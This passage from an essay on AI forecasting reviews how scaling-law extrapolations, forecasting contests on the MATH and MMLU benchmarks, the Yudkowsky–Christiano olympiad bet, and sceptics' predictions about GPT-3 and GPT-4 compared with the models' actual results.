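Going from 1.8 to 1.43 therefore takes (1.8 / 1.43)^23, or about 200 times the compute. GPT-3 had used about six times as much compute as the law predicts is needed for its loss, so reaching 1.43 would take 200 / 6, or 33 times GPT-3's training compute. That is about 10²⁵ operations, which would have cost some $43 million at Finnveden's price of 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. Because the exponent is 23, a small change in the loss changes the answer greatly. If GPT-3's loss were 1.75 instead of 1.8, the answer would be four times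 larger.

Finnveden thought near-top scores on all the benchmarks together would take at least a thousand times GPT-3's compute, costing about $1 billion at 2020 prices. Finnveden considered success more likely than not only at 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's compute, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better algorithms might cut that cost by a factor of ten, and five to ten years of cheaper hardware might bring it down to between $1 billion and $10 billion. Finnveden suspected that, if anything, the S-curves predicted too little improvement, because the scores so far lay close to a straight line.

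### PaLM and GPT-4 against the curves

Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, on 780 billion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, eight times GPT-3's total. Google hadn't reported a comparable loss, so in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) Finnveden inferred one from the model's size and data. Finnveden then added PaLM's scores to the graph without refitting the curves.

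PaLM's average score matched the trend, but its results varied by category. It beat the trend on SuperGLUE, the set of language tests that the Metaculus crowd had forecast. It also made large gains on ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool earlier models and on which only the largest GPT-3 had begun to improve. It was on trend for common sense and reading comprehension, and below trend for factual questions, unfinished passages and pronoun tests. The rough WinoGrande curve above would have predicted about 91% for PaLM, which was also too high.

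Finnveden gave little weight to the average's accuracy because the choice of categories was arbitrary. Algorithms had also improved in the two years since GPT-3, so a model that only just reached the old trend would have fallen below it without those improvements. The test also covered only a small part of the extrapolation, since eight times GPT-3's compute is less than one order of magnitude and Finnveden had extended the curves over five or six.

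In May 2023 Finnveden added PaLM-2 and GPT-4, but they tested the 2020 forecast even less. Finnveden knew GPT-4's scores on only a few of the benchmarks, and OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size or training data, which the method needs to place a model on the graph. Finnveden had also redrawn the horizontal axis using DeepMind's newer scaling laws, so a good fit would support the link between loss and test scores, but not the original estimates of compute and cost.

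### What the curves left out

In March 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper revised the recipe for splitting compute between model size and training data. Google had trained PaLM on only 1.4 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's figures imply about 21. With the same compute, Google could have trained a model of roughly 140 billion parameters on three trillion tokens and expected a better result. PaLM stayed on Finnveden's trend partly because Google had followed the older recipe that the trend assumed.

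The revision implied that test scores would rise sooner than earlier extrapolations had suggested, because a given amount of compute could reach a lower loss. But it also implied a longer wait under forecasts that fixed the number of parameters in advance, for instance by analogy with the brain, because each parameter now needed more data. When Finnveden reran one such forecast, the median estimate of the compute required rose about 300-fold.

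Estimating how much sooner the test scores should rise was harder. One reader overlaid DeepMind's charts and concluded that 10²⁵ operations would now achieve what had previously taken 10²⁷. Finnveden replied that the 2020 extrapolation had already assumed faster growth in data for very large models, so it already included part of the gain. The losses in the two papers also weren't comparable. DeepMind's formula doesn't allow a loss below 1.69, while the WinoGrande example above requires a loss of 1.43 on OpenAI's scale.

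The revision also weakened the case for racing to add parameters. At 21 tokens per parameter, Branwen's ten trillion parameters would need about 210 trillion tokens. Finnveden had put the largest public collection of web text at a little over one trillion tokens, and thought developers could find at least ten times as much if they had to. Branwen drew the right conclusion within weeks, predicting in the sequel that PaLM would mark the peak in size for models that use all their parameters on every token.

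Finnveden's curves had a second gap, because they described raw models that only continue a prompt. By 2022 developers were also training models on examples of instructions and on people's ratings of the answers, which is called instruction tuning. The best-known case was OpenAI's InstructGPT, from which ChatGPT descended. Researchers had also found that models solved more problems if they wrote out a chain of thought first. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* singles out chain of thought for its "really striking gains". It can raise a model's score without changing its loss, so on Finnveden's graph the model would move straight up, off the curve.

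In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how much such later training adds. On tests of knowledge, raw models scored close to the best that anyone had achieved with the same pretraining compute, but they scored far below the best on hard mathematics problems and following instructions. A forecaster who extended curves from raw models would therefore have been reasonably accurate about models' knowledge but inaccurate about their reasoning.

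### Predictable totals, unpredictable abilities

The forecast for PaLM was accurate on average but less accurate for individual categories. This illustrates a common criticism of this kind of forecasting, that compute predicts a model's total score but not its individual abilities. Much of the difference comes from averaging. If a forecaster is typically off by 15 points on each of 50 tasks and the errors are independent, the average will be off by only about two points. Errors that share a cause, such as a new training method, don't cancel out this way.

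The research group Epoch AI tested both parts of the criticism. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), it took models of 36 sizes, hid the results of the larger ones, fitted S-curves to the rest and compared the predictions with the hidden scores. For total scores on large collections of tasks, predictions for models with ten times more compute were off by six percentage points on average. Individual tasks were less predictable than totals, but still more predictable than chance. More than half had errors under 10%, but a minority had far larger ones, and steep rises were especially hard to predict from models that still scored badly.

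Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, were more pessimistic. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated widely or showed no trend. The team that ran the earlier study had nevertheless accurately predicted the average error on 17 of the tasks for a model with 20 times more compute. Both findings can be true because averaging hides irregular results on individual tasks.

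Some of the irregularity comes from the tests. Scores on one common-sense quiz rose steadily in one set of experiments and fluctuated in another, and Lourie and colleagues note that the two sets used different numbers of answer choices. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives an example from GPT-3, which reads numbers in irregular chunks of digits. Adding commas made it markedly better at five-digit addition, so part of its apparent inability to add came from how people had typed the question.

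Scoring methods also matter, as they did for GPT-3's sudden jump in addition. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a project that compared 25 sets of training text by the probability models gave to right answers, instead of the number of right answers. On five well-known benchmarks, experiments with 0.01% of the final compute were enough to make the results more than 80% predictable. This helps developers choose between training sets, but that is easier than predicting when a model will first be able to do something. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from several studies that better scoring removes only some of the irregularity.

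Finnveden's crucial assumption was that two models with the same loss do equally well on tests. Work reviewed in *Small-Scale Experiments* supports this for models trained on the same data, but the assumption can fail when the data differ. Lourie and colleagues found that changing the text used to compute the loss could reverse which of two training sets seemed better for a given task. The eight GPT-3 models were all trained on the same data, so the assumption was safe for the points Finnveden fitted, but it was less safe for PaLM, whose training data Google had assembled separately.

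In the largest recent test, Zhang and colleagues examined whether such curves stay valid as methods change, using results from about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they drew a line that only the top 2% of models with a given pretraining compute should exceed, then checked it against models from the next few months. On four benchmarks, the share above the line stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. This result is encouraging, but the standard was loose, since the share could double and still pass. A flat line that ignored compute missed its target by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. Each check also covered only about three months and stayed within the range of compute of the earlier models, so it tested whether the curves held steady over time, not whether they extend to larger models.

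The clearest exception was difficult mathematics, where newer models kept scoring above the line set by earlier models with the same compute. At about three times GPT-3's compute, the line stood at 54% on the hardest problems in a standard competition mathematics benchmark, and it was still rising.

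## 2022 to 2025: predicted scores in mathematics and exams

A simpler kind of forecast had already proved wrong about difficult mathematics in 2022. In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

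Steinhardt's group had helped create two of the four benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. MATH has 12,500 problems from American high school competitions, and a model gets credit only for the exact final answer. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams. The other two benchmarks test vision. Something Something v2 measures how well a system recognises what happens in short videos, and the CIFAR-10 question was about how many small images a system labels correctly after someone has altered them slightly to fool it.

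The prizes totaled $30,000 over the four years and also covered two questions about computing power. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so the average payout was about $20 per person for each question each year.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
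| CIFAR-10 (altered images) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% credible intervals. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would miss two or more only about 5% of the time. DeepMind's Gopher model exceeded the MMLU forecast after four months, scoring 60% in December 2021. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which demonstrated the new method for balancing model size and training data, set the final MMLU figure in March 2022.

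The error on MATH was far larger. The best score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the crowd expected 13% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. According to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on AI by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, the forecasters thought a score above 20% in June 2022 was extremely unlikely. The actual score that month was close to the 52% they had expected in 2025.

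In 2021, Steinhardt thought the crowd was too optimistic. He wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have reached even 50%, and he found it hard to believe that models might reach 80% by 2028. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who entered the contest, also expected slower progress than the crowd on MATH and MMLU.

### Possible excuses

Hypermind's software capped the standard deviation of each forecast, at a level that varied by question, so some entrants had to express more confidence than they had. Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that, without the cap, the MMLU result would have fallen inside Lifland's own 90% interval, but was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above the 95th percentile.

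A separate forecast makes low pay and a lack of skill less likely explanations for the miss. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The group used software without a cap. Samotsvety gave about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026, and Google reached that score in 2022.

The first year's error looked worse because Google published its result on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. Had the result come out a day later, the published record at resolution would still have been 6.9%, and the crowd would have overshot by nearly six points. But the underestimate would only have moved to the next round, for which the forecast was 21%.

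### Where the jump came from

The model that scored 50.3% was Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google's team trained the finished PaLM models further on scientific preprints and on web pages containing mathematics. The team kept the code that displays formulas on those pages. Programs that cleaned web pages for earlier collections had often removed this code, and the formulas were lost with it.

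They then had the model answer each problem many times (64 times for the largest version) and took the most common final answer, a method called majority voting. The table gives the MATH scores at each stage.

| Parameters | PaLM | After training on mathematics | With majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

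For the largest model, extra training on mathematical text added 25 points and voting added 17. Model size mattered much less. The 8-billion-parameter model with the extra training beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM without it, and going from 62 to 540 billion parameters added only seven points to the final score.

Voting works because a model's wrong answers are usually spread across many possibilities. Suppose a model finds the right answer in 30% of its attempts and gives no particular wrong answer in more than 10%. A single attempt will usually fail, but the most common of 64 answers will almost always be correct. If the model is right 5% of the time and makes the same mistake 20% of the time, voting makes it less likely to be correct.

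The contribution of chain of thought is harder to isolate, because the prompt contained worked solutions at every stage. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, reports that chain of thought had raised PaLM's score by about 40 points on a set of school word problems and by roughly 5 to 25 on other tasks. On MATH, plain PaLM scored only 8.8% with chain of thought. Writing out steps probably helped little until the model had been trained on enough mathematics to get the steps right.

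The largest Minerva was trained on 26 billion tokens after PaLM's 780 billion, which added only about 3% to the training compute. Anyone using a curve like Finnveden's, which relates scores to compute, would have expected almost no change.

Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested OpenAI's newest public model, a descendant of GPT-3, on MATH. It scored 19.1% with no extra training or voting, well above the crowd's forecast. So the published record of 6.9% understated what existing models could do. Forecasters who start from a record should ask how many people have tried to beat it, and by the summer of 2021 few had tried on MATH.

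### What the forecasters could have known

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the benchmark, gave reason for pessimism. It calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% if the existing trend with size continued. This roughly matches the paper's results for GPT-2, where going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters raised the score from 5.4% to 6.9%. At that rate of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size, the remaining 33 points would take about 26 tenfold increases. Minerva passed 40% with a model more than 10²³ times smaller than the paper had calculated.

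The trend behind the number held up fairly well, though the number looks absurd now. Extended to PaLM's size, the trend gives about 10%, and PaLM scored 8.8% before its extra training. The comparison is loose because the GPT-2 models had trained on mathematics exercises and PaLM had not. Hendrycks and colleagues correctly said that larger models alone would not be enough and that large gains would take better methods. Those methods arrived within 16 months and were simpler than the paper's call for "new algorithmic advancements" suggests.

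There was a strong hint in the same paper that training on mathematical text would help. Hendrycks and colleagues had put together a large set of training exercises, and a model with 0.1 billion parameters trained on them did about as well as a version of GPT-3 130 times larger. Someone was likely to try training a much bigger model on mathematical text. The evidence on chain of thought was misleading, because the models of early 2021 did worse when they wrote out a solution first. A careful reader could have foreseen only part of the jump.

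Earlier benchmarks also gave reason to expect rapid gains. Steinhardt's 2022 post refers to a chart of progress on many of them, in which scores often rose sharply soon after release and then improved more slowly. One reader of the contest results mentioned LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader thought that even 80% on MATH should have been given more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards.

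That pattern is less reliable than it looks, because the benchmarks in such charts tend to be ones that researchers worked on and beat. Progress on the altered images in the same contest was slower than forecasters expected. The median forecast of 13% on the mathematics test was a reasonable guess, since few had attempted the test, but forecasters were wrong to treat anything over 20% as extremely unlikely.

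### The later rounds

In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023, after an hour's discussion with the research group. The record score on the MATH benchmark had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, which would take it to 85% by then. Because progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after the first jump, the group assumed the score would rise at 60% of that pace and forecast 71%.

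They also listed possible improvements. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva had produced a correct solution at least once in 256 attempts on at least 68% of the problems, but voting picked the right answer on only 43%. A better way of choosing among answers could therefore add up to 25 points. When they added up the likely gains from this and other changes, they again got 71%. Steinhardt allowed a 12% chance of no real progress, moved slightly towards the Metaculus crowd's 74%, and settled on a median of 73%, with an 80% interval from 55% to 90%.

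A version of GPT-4 set the record at 69.6%, close to the median. On MMLU, Steinhardt's median was 82% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

Hypermind's crowd did worse, even though its forecasts closed a month later. In July it forecast 64.1% for MATH, which was not far off, but only 72.5% for MMLU. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that simple arithmetic gave a higher figure for MMLU. Chinchilla held the MMLU record with 67.5%, but it got only 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the test. Minerva got 75.0% on those. Using Minerva for those subjects and Chinchilla for the rest gives 67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) / 3 = 74.2%, so the crowd's forecast for a year ahead was below what the two models could already achieve together.

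Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, ranks Metaculus first, narrowly ahead of Steinhardt's own forecasts, followed by entrants to the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and then Hypermind. Two questions are too few to support a reliable ranking. The review is more useful for checking whether the reasons behind the forecasts were right, as well as the numbers. Steinhardt guesses that about eight points of the gain on MATH came from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, and about nine from GPT-4's greater size and better balance of size and data. Most of these factors were on the 2022 list, but Steinhardt had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data. The breakdown is rough because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's design.

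A better method of choosing among answers would have added about ten points, but the result didn't count because the model had trained on data that the rules excluded. In August 2023 another team reported 84.3% by letting GPT-4 write and run programs. Readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether this score should count, since the people in the original comparison had worked without calculators.

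In 2021, the contest's crowd predicted a score of 52% on MATH by 30 June 2025, the contest's last date. Barnett (2021)ασked Metaculus users a similar question in December 2021, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, with a deadline at the start of 2025. It resolved at 94.8%, so the record in June was at least that high. The Metaculus crowd's last forecast was 95%, but this is little evidence of foresight because the question stayed open until the day it resolved.

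The crowd in 2021 predicted that the best model would score 52% and so get 48% of the problems wrong. It got about 5% wrong, so the crowd expected about nine times as many mistakes as the model made. In July 2022, after seeing Minerva, Metaculus forecasters predicted 88% for the same date, which implies a little over twice as many mistakes as the model made. They also predicted 93% on MMLU in 2025, and leading models did score above 90%, which is roughly expert level (89.8% according to Planned Obsolescence).

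One view in the discussion of Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective* was that these misses should change opinions of AI forecasts in general, but "not too strongly", because the 2021 audit of Metaculus had found weak evidence of the opposite error. The yearly rounds also add less evidence than they seem to, because their forecasts failed for the same reason. Minerva's score of 50.3% also exceeded the 2021 forecasts of 21% for 2023 and 31% for 2024.

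### The olympiad wager

MATH problems come from old contests whose solutions are often on the web, so later models may have seen some of the answers. The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students, avoids this problem because it has six new questions every July. In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent writers on the dangers of advanced AI, made a bet about the Olympiad.

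Christiano and Yudkowsky had been debating whether AI would advance gradually or in jumps. Christiano expected most measurable progress to follow fairly steady trends. Yudkowsky thought that smooth curves were little help in predicting when the abilities people care about would appear. They had trouble finding a prediction on which they clearly differed, until Yudkowsky said he would not be at all surprised if an AI won a gold medal in 2024. Christiano put the chance at about 1%.

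Christiano first gave an AI less than a 4% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025, then went through the IMO papers from 2011 to 2020, imagining how a very good theorem prover would do. Gold looked unlikely in four of those years, difficult but possible in another four, and possible in two. Gold usually takes five full solutions, but four are enough in some years, and an AI would have four attempts between 2022 and 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives the final probabilities as 8% for Christiano and at least 16% for Yudkowsky, later treated as exactly 16%. The Metaculus crowd also put the chance of gold by 2025 at about 8%, and its median date was 2039.

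Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so if it happened, an observer who had trusted them equally should favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If it didn't, the observer should favour Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to one.

Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, a result Christiano had said in advance would not settle his debate with Yudkowsky. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold a year later. The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) reports that both companies used general-purpose reasoning models, each of which solved five of the six problems. Yudkowsky and Christiano had mostly discussed specialised theorem provers.

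Only Google had officially entered, and the olympiad certified its result, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI tested its model on the same problems and announced its score first. The wager's wording also left some doubt about whether the AI had to exist before the 2025 olympiad or only by the end of that year. Christiano explained in a clarification for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the wager, that a long delay would matter because developers might adjust a system after seeing the problems. The market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

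Yudkowsky won, but his forecast was also poor. On this one question, his 16% has a Brier score of 0.71 and the losing 8% has a score of 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The Metaculus median was 14 years too late. After Minerva's result in 2022, Metaculus forecasters shortened their estimate of the time until an AI won olympiad gold from about ten years to seven, which still put it in 2029.

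Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, in any of the four years. A jury member for a similar contest objected that the two probabilities were too close, because an AI could win gold on the kinds of problem that suit machines while failing on the hardest. The 2025 results fit that objection. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) notes that none of the gold-winning models solved problem six, but that several systems got full marks in July 2026. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* names the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu as the first to announce a perfect score.

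### What one result can show about gradual progress

Christiano had written beforehand how a gold medal would change other estimates. The chance of transformative AI by 2040 would go from 25% to about 40%, and the chance of a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. These changes would multiply the odds by 2 and 2.3.

These are large changes to base on one contest. Christiano cautioned that few people had worked on automated theorem proving, so there was no real trend to extend, and a burst of spending could bring quick gains even if well-funded fields advance steadily. He added that the wager mainly tested an intuition about a field in which he had never worked. One reader thought that doubling one's relative trust in Yudkowsky was far too much, given how little time Yudkowsky or Christiano had spent on the question. The reader suggested a factor of 1.05, and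 Christiano largely agreed.

The result better supports another argument Yudkowsky made in the debate. He argued that people who say something won't happen within five or ten years tend to keep saying so until shortly before it happens, and can seldom rule anything out more than about two years ahead. The MATH forecasters were wrong about what would happen less than a year ahead. But this argument is easiest to support with events that did happen. In the 2021 audit of Metaculus, fewer of the predicted developments had arrived on time than the crowd expected, and a forecaster who refused to rule anything out would have done badly on those questions.

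The olympiad results can support either side of the debate over whether progress is gradual. Gold in 2025 was a shock to anyone relying on the 2021 forecasts, but it followed a climb in MATH scores from 50% to 70% to 95% and a silver medal the summer before. Christiano was wrong about how soon a machine would win gold, but this doesn't rule out gradual progress, because a steady trend can be fast, and in 2021 there were too few results to show how fast this one would be.

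## 2023: what GPT-4 was expected to be unable to do

The forecasters who underestimated mathematics scores still expected them to rise. Other writers in 2020 and 2021 argued that a bigger model of the same kind would keep making GPT-3's mistakes, or that it could never understand language. Many of them were thinking of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

### Grape juice and bathing suits

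Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published the best-known attack on GPT-3, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, in MIT Technology Review in August 2020. They wrote the openings of everyday stories and had GPT-3 continue them. In one, someone with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In GPT-3's continuations of two others, a lawyer with a stained suit wore a bathing suit to court, and a host sawed a door in half to get a wide table through the doorway.

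Marcus and Davis blamed the way GPT-3 learns. It "learns correlations between words, and nothing more", they wrote, so it ended the juice story with a death because similar phrases often come before one, without working out whether the two juices are safe to mix. They expected defenders to reply that a better prompt would fix the answer, and they found one themselves. When they turned the story into a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 chose the safe answer. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a forum post, describes a similar success with questions that GPT-2 had failed, posed to GPT-3 as a conversation with Stephen Hawking. But a user can't tell in advance which wording will work, so Marcus and Davis concluded that nobody should trust the answers. This is the strongest part of their case because it doesn't depend on what happens inside the model.

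*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis deliberately chose hard prompts and dropped any that a game built on GPT-3 handled well, and they called the totals "essentially meaningless".

### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued from definitions rather than from models' mistakes. They defined form as the visible or audible side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and something outside language that the speaker wants to achieve with it. Understanding "Open the window!" therefore requires working out from the words what the speaker wants. They argued that because a language model is trained only on words, it can't learn this relation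 from any amount of text.

They illustrated this with a story about two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable, learns to predict one person's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply plausibly with praise. But when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has no useful answer, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world.

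The argument's first claim is that a system trained only on form doesn't understand. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that this follows from the definition, so no test result can count against it. The second claim, that such a system would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", is a prediction about behaviour, but it doesn't specify the test. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay sympathetic to Bender and Koller, reads the story as an illustration and notes that the prediction is weak, because a model could pass a thousand tests and there might still be one it would fail.

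Bender and Koller made one claim that anyone could check, which was that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond "any pure LM", a model trained only to predict text. Their evidence was that GPT-2 had tried five times without giving a correct answer. By the time they presented the paper in July 2020, GPT-3 had already got every two-digit addition right. *To Dissect an Octopus* explains why the inference was risky. GPT-2 was trained to produce likely web text, which can include wrong sums, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. The same reasoning applies to the failures on Marcus and Davis's stories.

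Bender and Koller came close to proposing a second test. Some programs learn to translate from separate text in two languages, with no translations to copy. Bender and Koller wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, which a critic can say about any task once a machine has learned it.

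Most replies to the octopus argument depend on what "understanding" means. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that text is obviously enough for knowing how words relate to one another, but obviously not enough for being able to act. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) shows that a simple linear transformation lines up the internal representations of models trained only on text with those of models trained only on images, so text seems to carry much of the structure of the visible world. That is more than many sceptics expected. But Bender and Koller had already accepted that text contains a partial reflection of meaning, and finding the transformation normally requires matching pairs of words and pictures, which supply the link they say is missing.

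GPT-4 can't show whether Bender and Koller were right either. OpenAI trained it to accept images and used people's ratings of its answers, and Bender and Koller had conceded that a model might learn some meaning from such data. Even if their argument is sound, by 2023 it no longer applied to the leading models.

### What nostalgebraist took back

In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, complained that OpenAI had merely enlarged that model and then spent the paper chasing benchmark scores that smaller, fine-tuned models could already match. On one graph, performance improved with the first worked example in the prompt and hardly at all after that. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 fifty solved problems in the arithmetic tests, and nostalgebraist questioned whether the fiftieth could teach it anything the forty-ninth had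 not. The post argued that a model that knows addition shouldn't need the examples, and that although it would be astonishing if a model could infer any rule from examples, showing this would require made-up rules rather than ordinary sums. OpenAI's paper gave little space to the result nostalgebraist found most remarkable, which was that GPT-3 used invented words correctly in six out of six attempts.

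In a later review, nostalgebraist stood by most of this but withdrew the remark that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting of its kind imaginable in 2020. Nostalgebraist also admitted to having been overconfident that enlarged models are fundamentally like smaller ones, a claim they still believed but no longer treated as settled. The correction that matters most for forecasting concerns the assumption that nobody would seriously use a model by typing examples into it. OpenAI began offering that within weeks. The doubts about few-shot learning have held up better, since most people now give a model instructions rather than fifty examples.

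### Fifteen prompts, tried again

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander predicted in *My Bet* that larger models would correct mistakes like these. Alexander tested an improved GPT-3 on nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six that an earlier GPT-3 had failed. It got five to seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly they are marked, and Alexander gave it four and a half out of six on the GPT-3 prompts.

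Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by running 80 of their examples through the new version, which succeeded on 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. They objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so the results could show improvement but never decline. For example, GPT-3 correctly counted seven frogs on a log in 2020 after two of six left and three joined, but in 2022 it counted five. If a model got each prompt right half the time by luck, retesting only its failures would make it appear to have fixed half of them, even if it had not improved.

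That objection is much weaker against GPT-4. In March 2023 a user gave it all 15 prompts and it answered every one correctly. A model with a 50% chance on each would do that about once in 33,000 attempts, if the prompts are independent. The test was still easier than Davis and Marcus's. Nine of the 15 prompts came from the earlier attack on GPT-2, and the improved GPT-3 had already got most of those right. The user's request for short answers also made it clearer that the stories were questions. Davis and Marcus marked more strictly, too, failing one otherwise good answer about eating soup without a spoon because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork.

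A more serious objection is that GPT-4's training data probably included the prompts, which were widely available online. Similar suspicions predated its release. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a question about a meaningless correlation that GPT-3 used to answer with varied nonsense and now answered with the same sensible sentence every time. Somebody at OpenAI may have corrected the answer by hand, but the newer GPT-3 was much less variable in general. Alexander tried the bathing-suit story separately from Davis and Marcus, and the first 15 words of the two answers were almost identical.

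Defenders of GPT-4 replied that web pages about the prompts mostly reprint GPT-3's wrong answers, so copying them would have reproduced the mistakes. OpenAI could still have written correct answers for its training set. Rewording the questions is a better check. In 2022, Alexander had tried a similar example alongside each original prompt and found no sign of cheating. A user who altered a couple of the prompts for GPT-4 found that it did just as well.

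GPT-4's results on less familiar problems were mixed. Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, acknowledged a large improvement over its predecessor but concluded from 21 varied problems that GPT-4 could not reason. *Humans in Humans Out* (2023) compared GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a set of reasoning problems. GPT-4 showed more common sense than GPT-3 but also committed more of the fallacies that people commit. GPT-3.5 gave fewer correct answers than either, which supports Davis and Marcus's warning that a new version can lose abilities.

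The tests then became harder. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists mathematics and science problems for a preview of o1 in October 2024, whereas earlier tests had involved soup and cranberry juice. In February 2025, during a dispute about Marcus's newer examples, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* argued that reasoning models do much better on such tasks because they can check their own work. Marcus and Davis had described GPT-3 as doing "a massive act of cutting and pasting". That description is now untenable for its successors, because memorised answers can't explain the perfect scores on the new olympiad questions of July 2026, or Claude Fable 5.2's solutions to two open problems in black-hole physics. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about how well models reason about furniture and doorways, which was Marcus and Davis's original complaint.

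### The list of April 2021

In April 2021, users of the forum LessWrong answered the question *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?* Many of them named a task and some gave a threshold, so their answers are easier to grade than the essays. In the discussion, GPT-4 meant an OpenAI model with "GPT" in its name, at least ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 and a release date before the end of 2022. GPT-4 came out ten weeks after that deadline, so strictly every prediction lapsed, but the predictions are judged below as if it had been released in time.

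| Task | GPT-4 in 2023 | Leading models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply five- or six-digit numbers with over 90% accuracy | No, unless it could run code | Yes |
| Answer more than half the end-of-chapter questions in a school science book | Yes | Yes |
| Do somebody's taxes | Only parts of the job | Can fill in the forms |
| Give a legal move in each of 1,000 random chess games | No | Yes, if it can run code |
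| Play Go better than AlphaGo Zero | No | Doubtful without a Go program |
| Judge whether its own answers are any good | Sometimes | Much better, but not always |
| Make tea by controlling a robot | No | Adapted models do simple household jobs |

The doubters did well on GPT-4 itself, but some of their claims carried almost no risk. One commenter predicted that it wouldn't beat AlphaGo Zero, a specialised DeepMind program that had learned from millions of games. Hardly anyone expected a text predictor to do that. The same commenter gave 95% to the slightly riskier claim that GPT-4 wouldn't win half its games against a Go program of average amateur strength. That was also right, and its Brier score is 0.0025.

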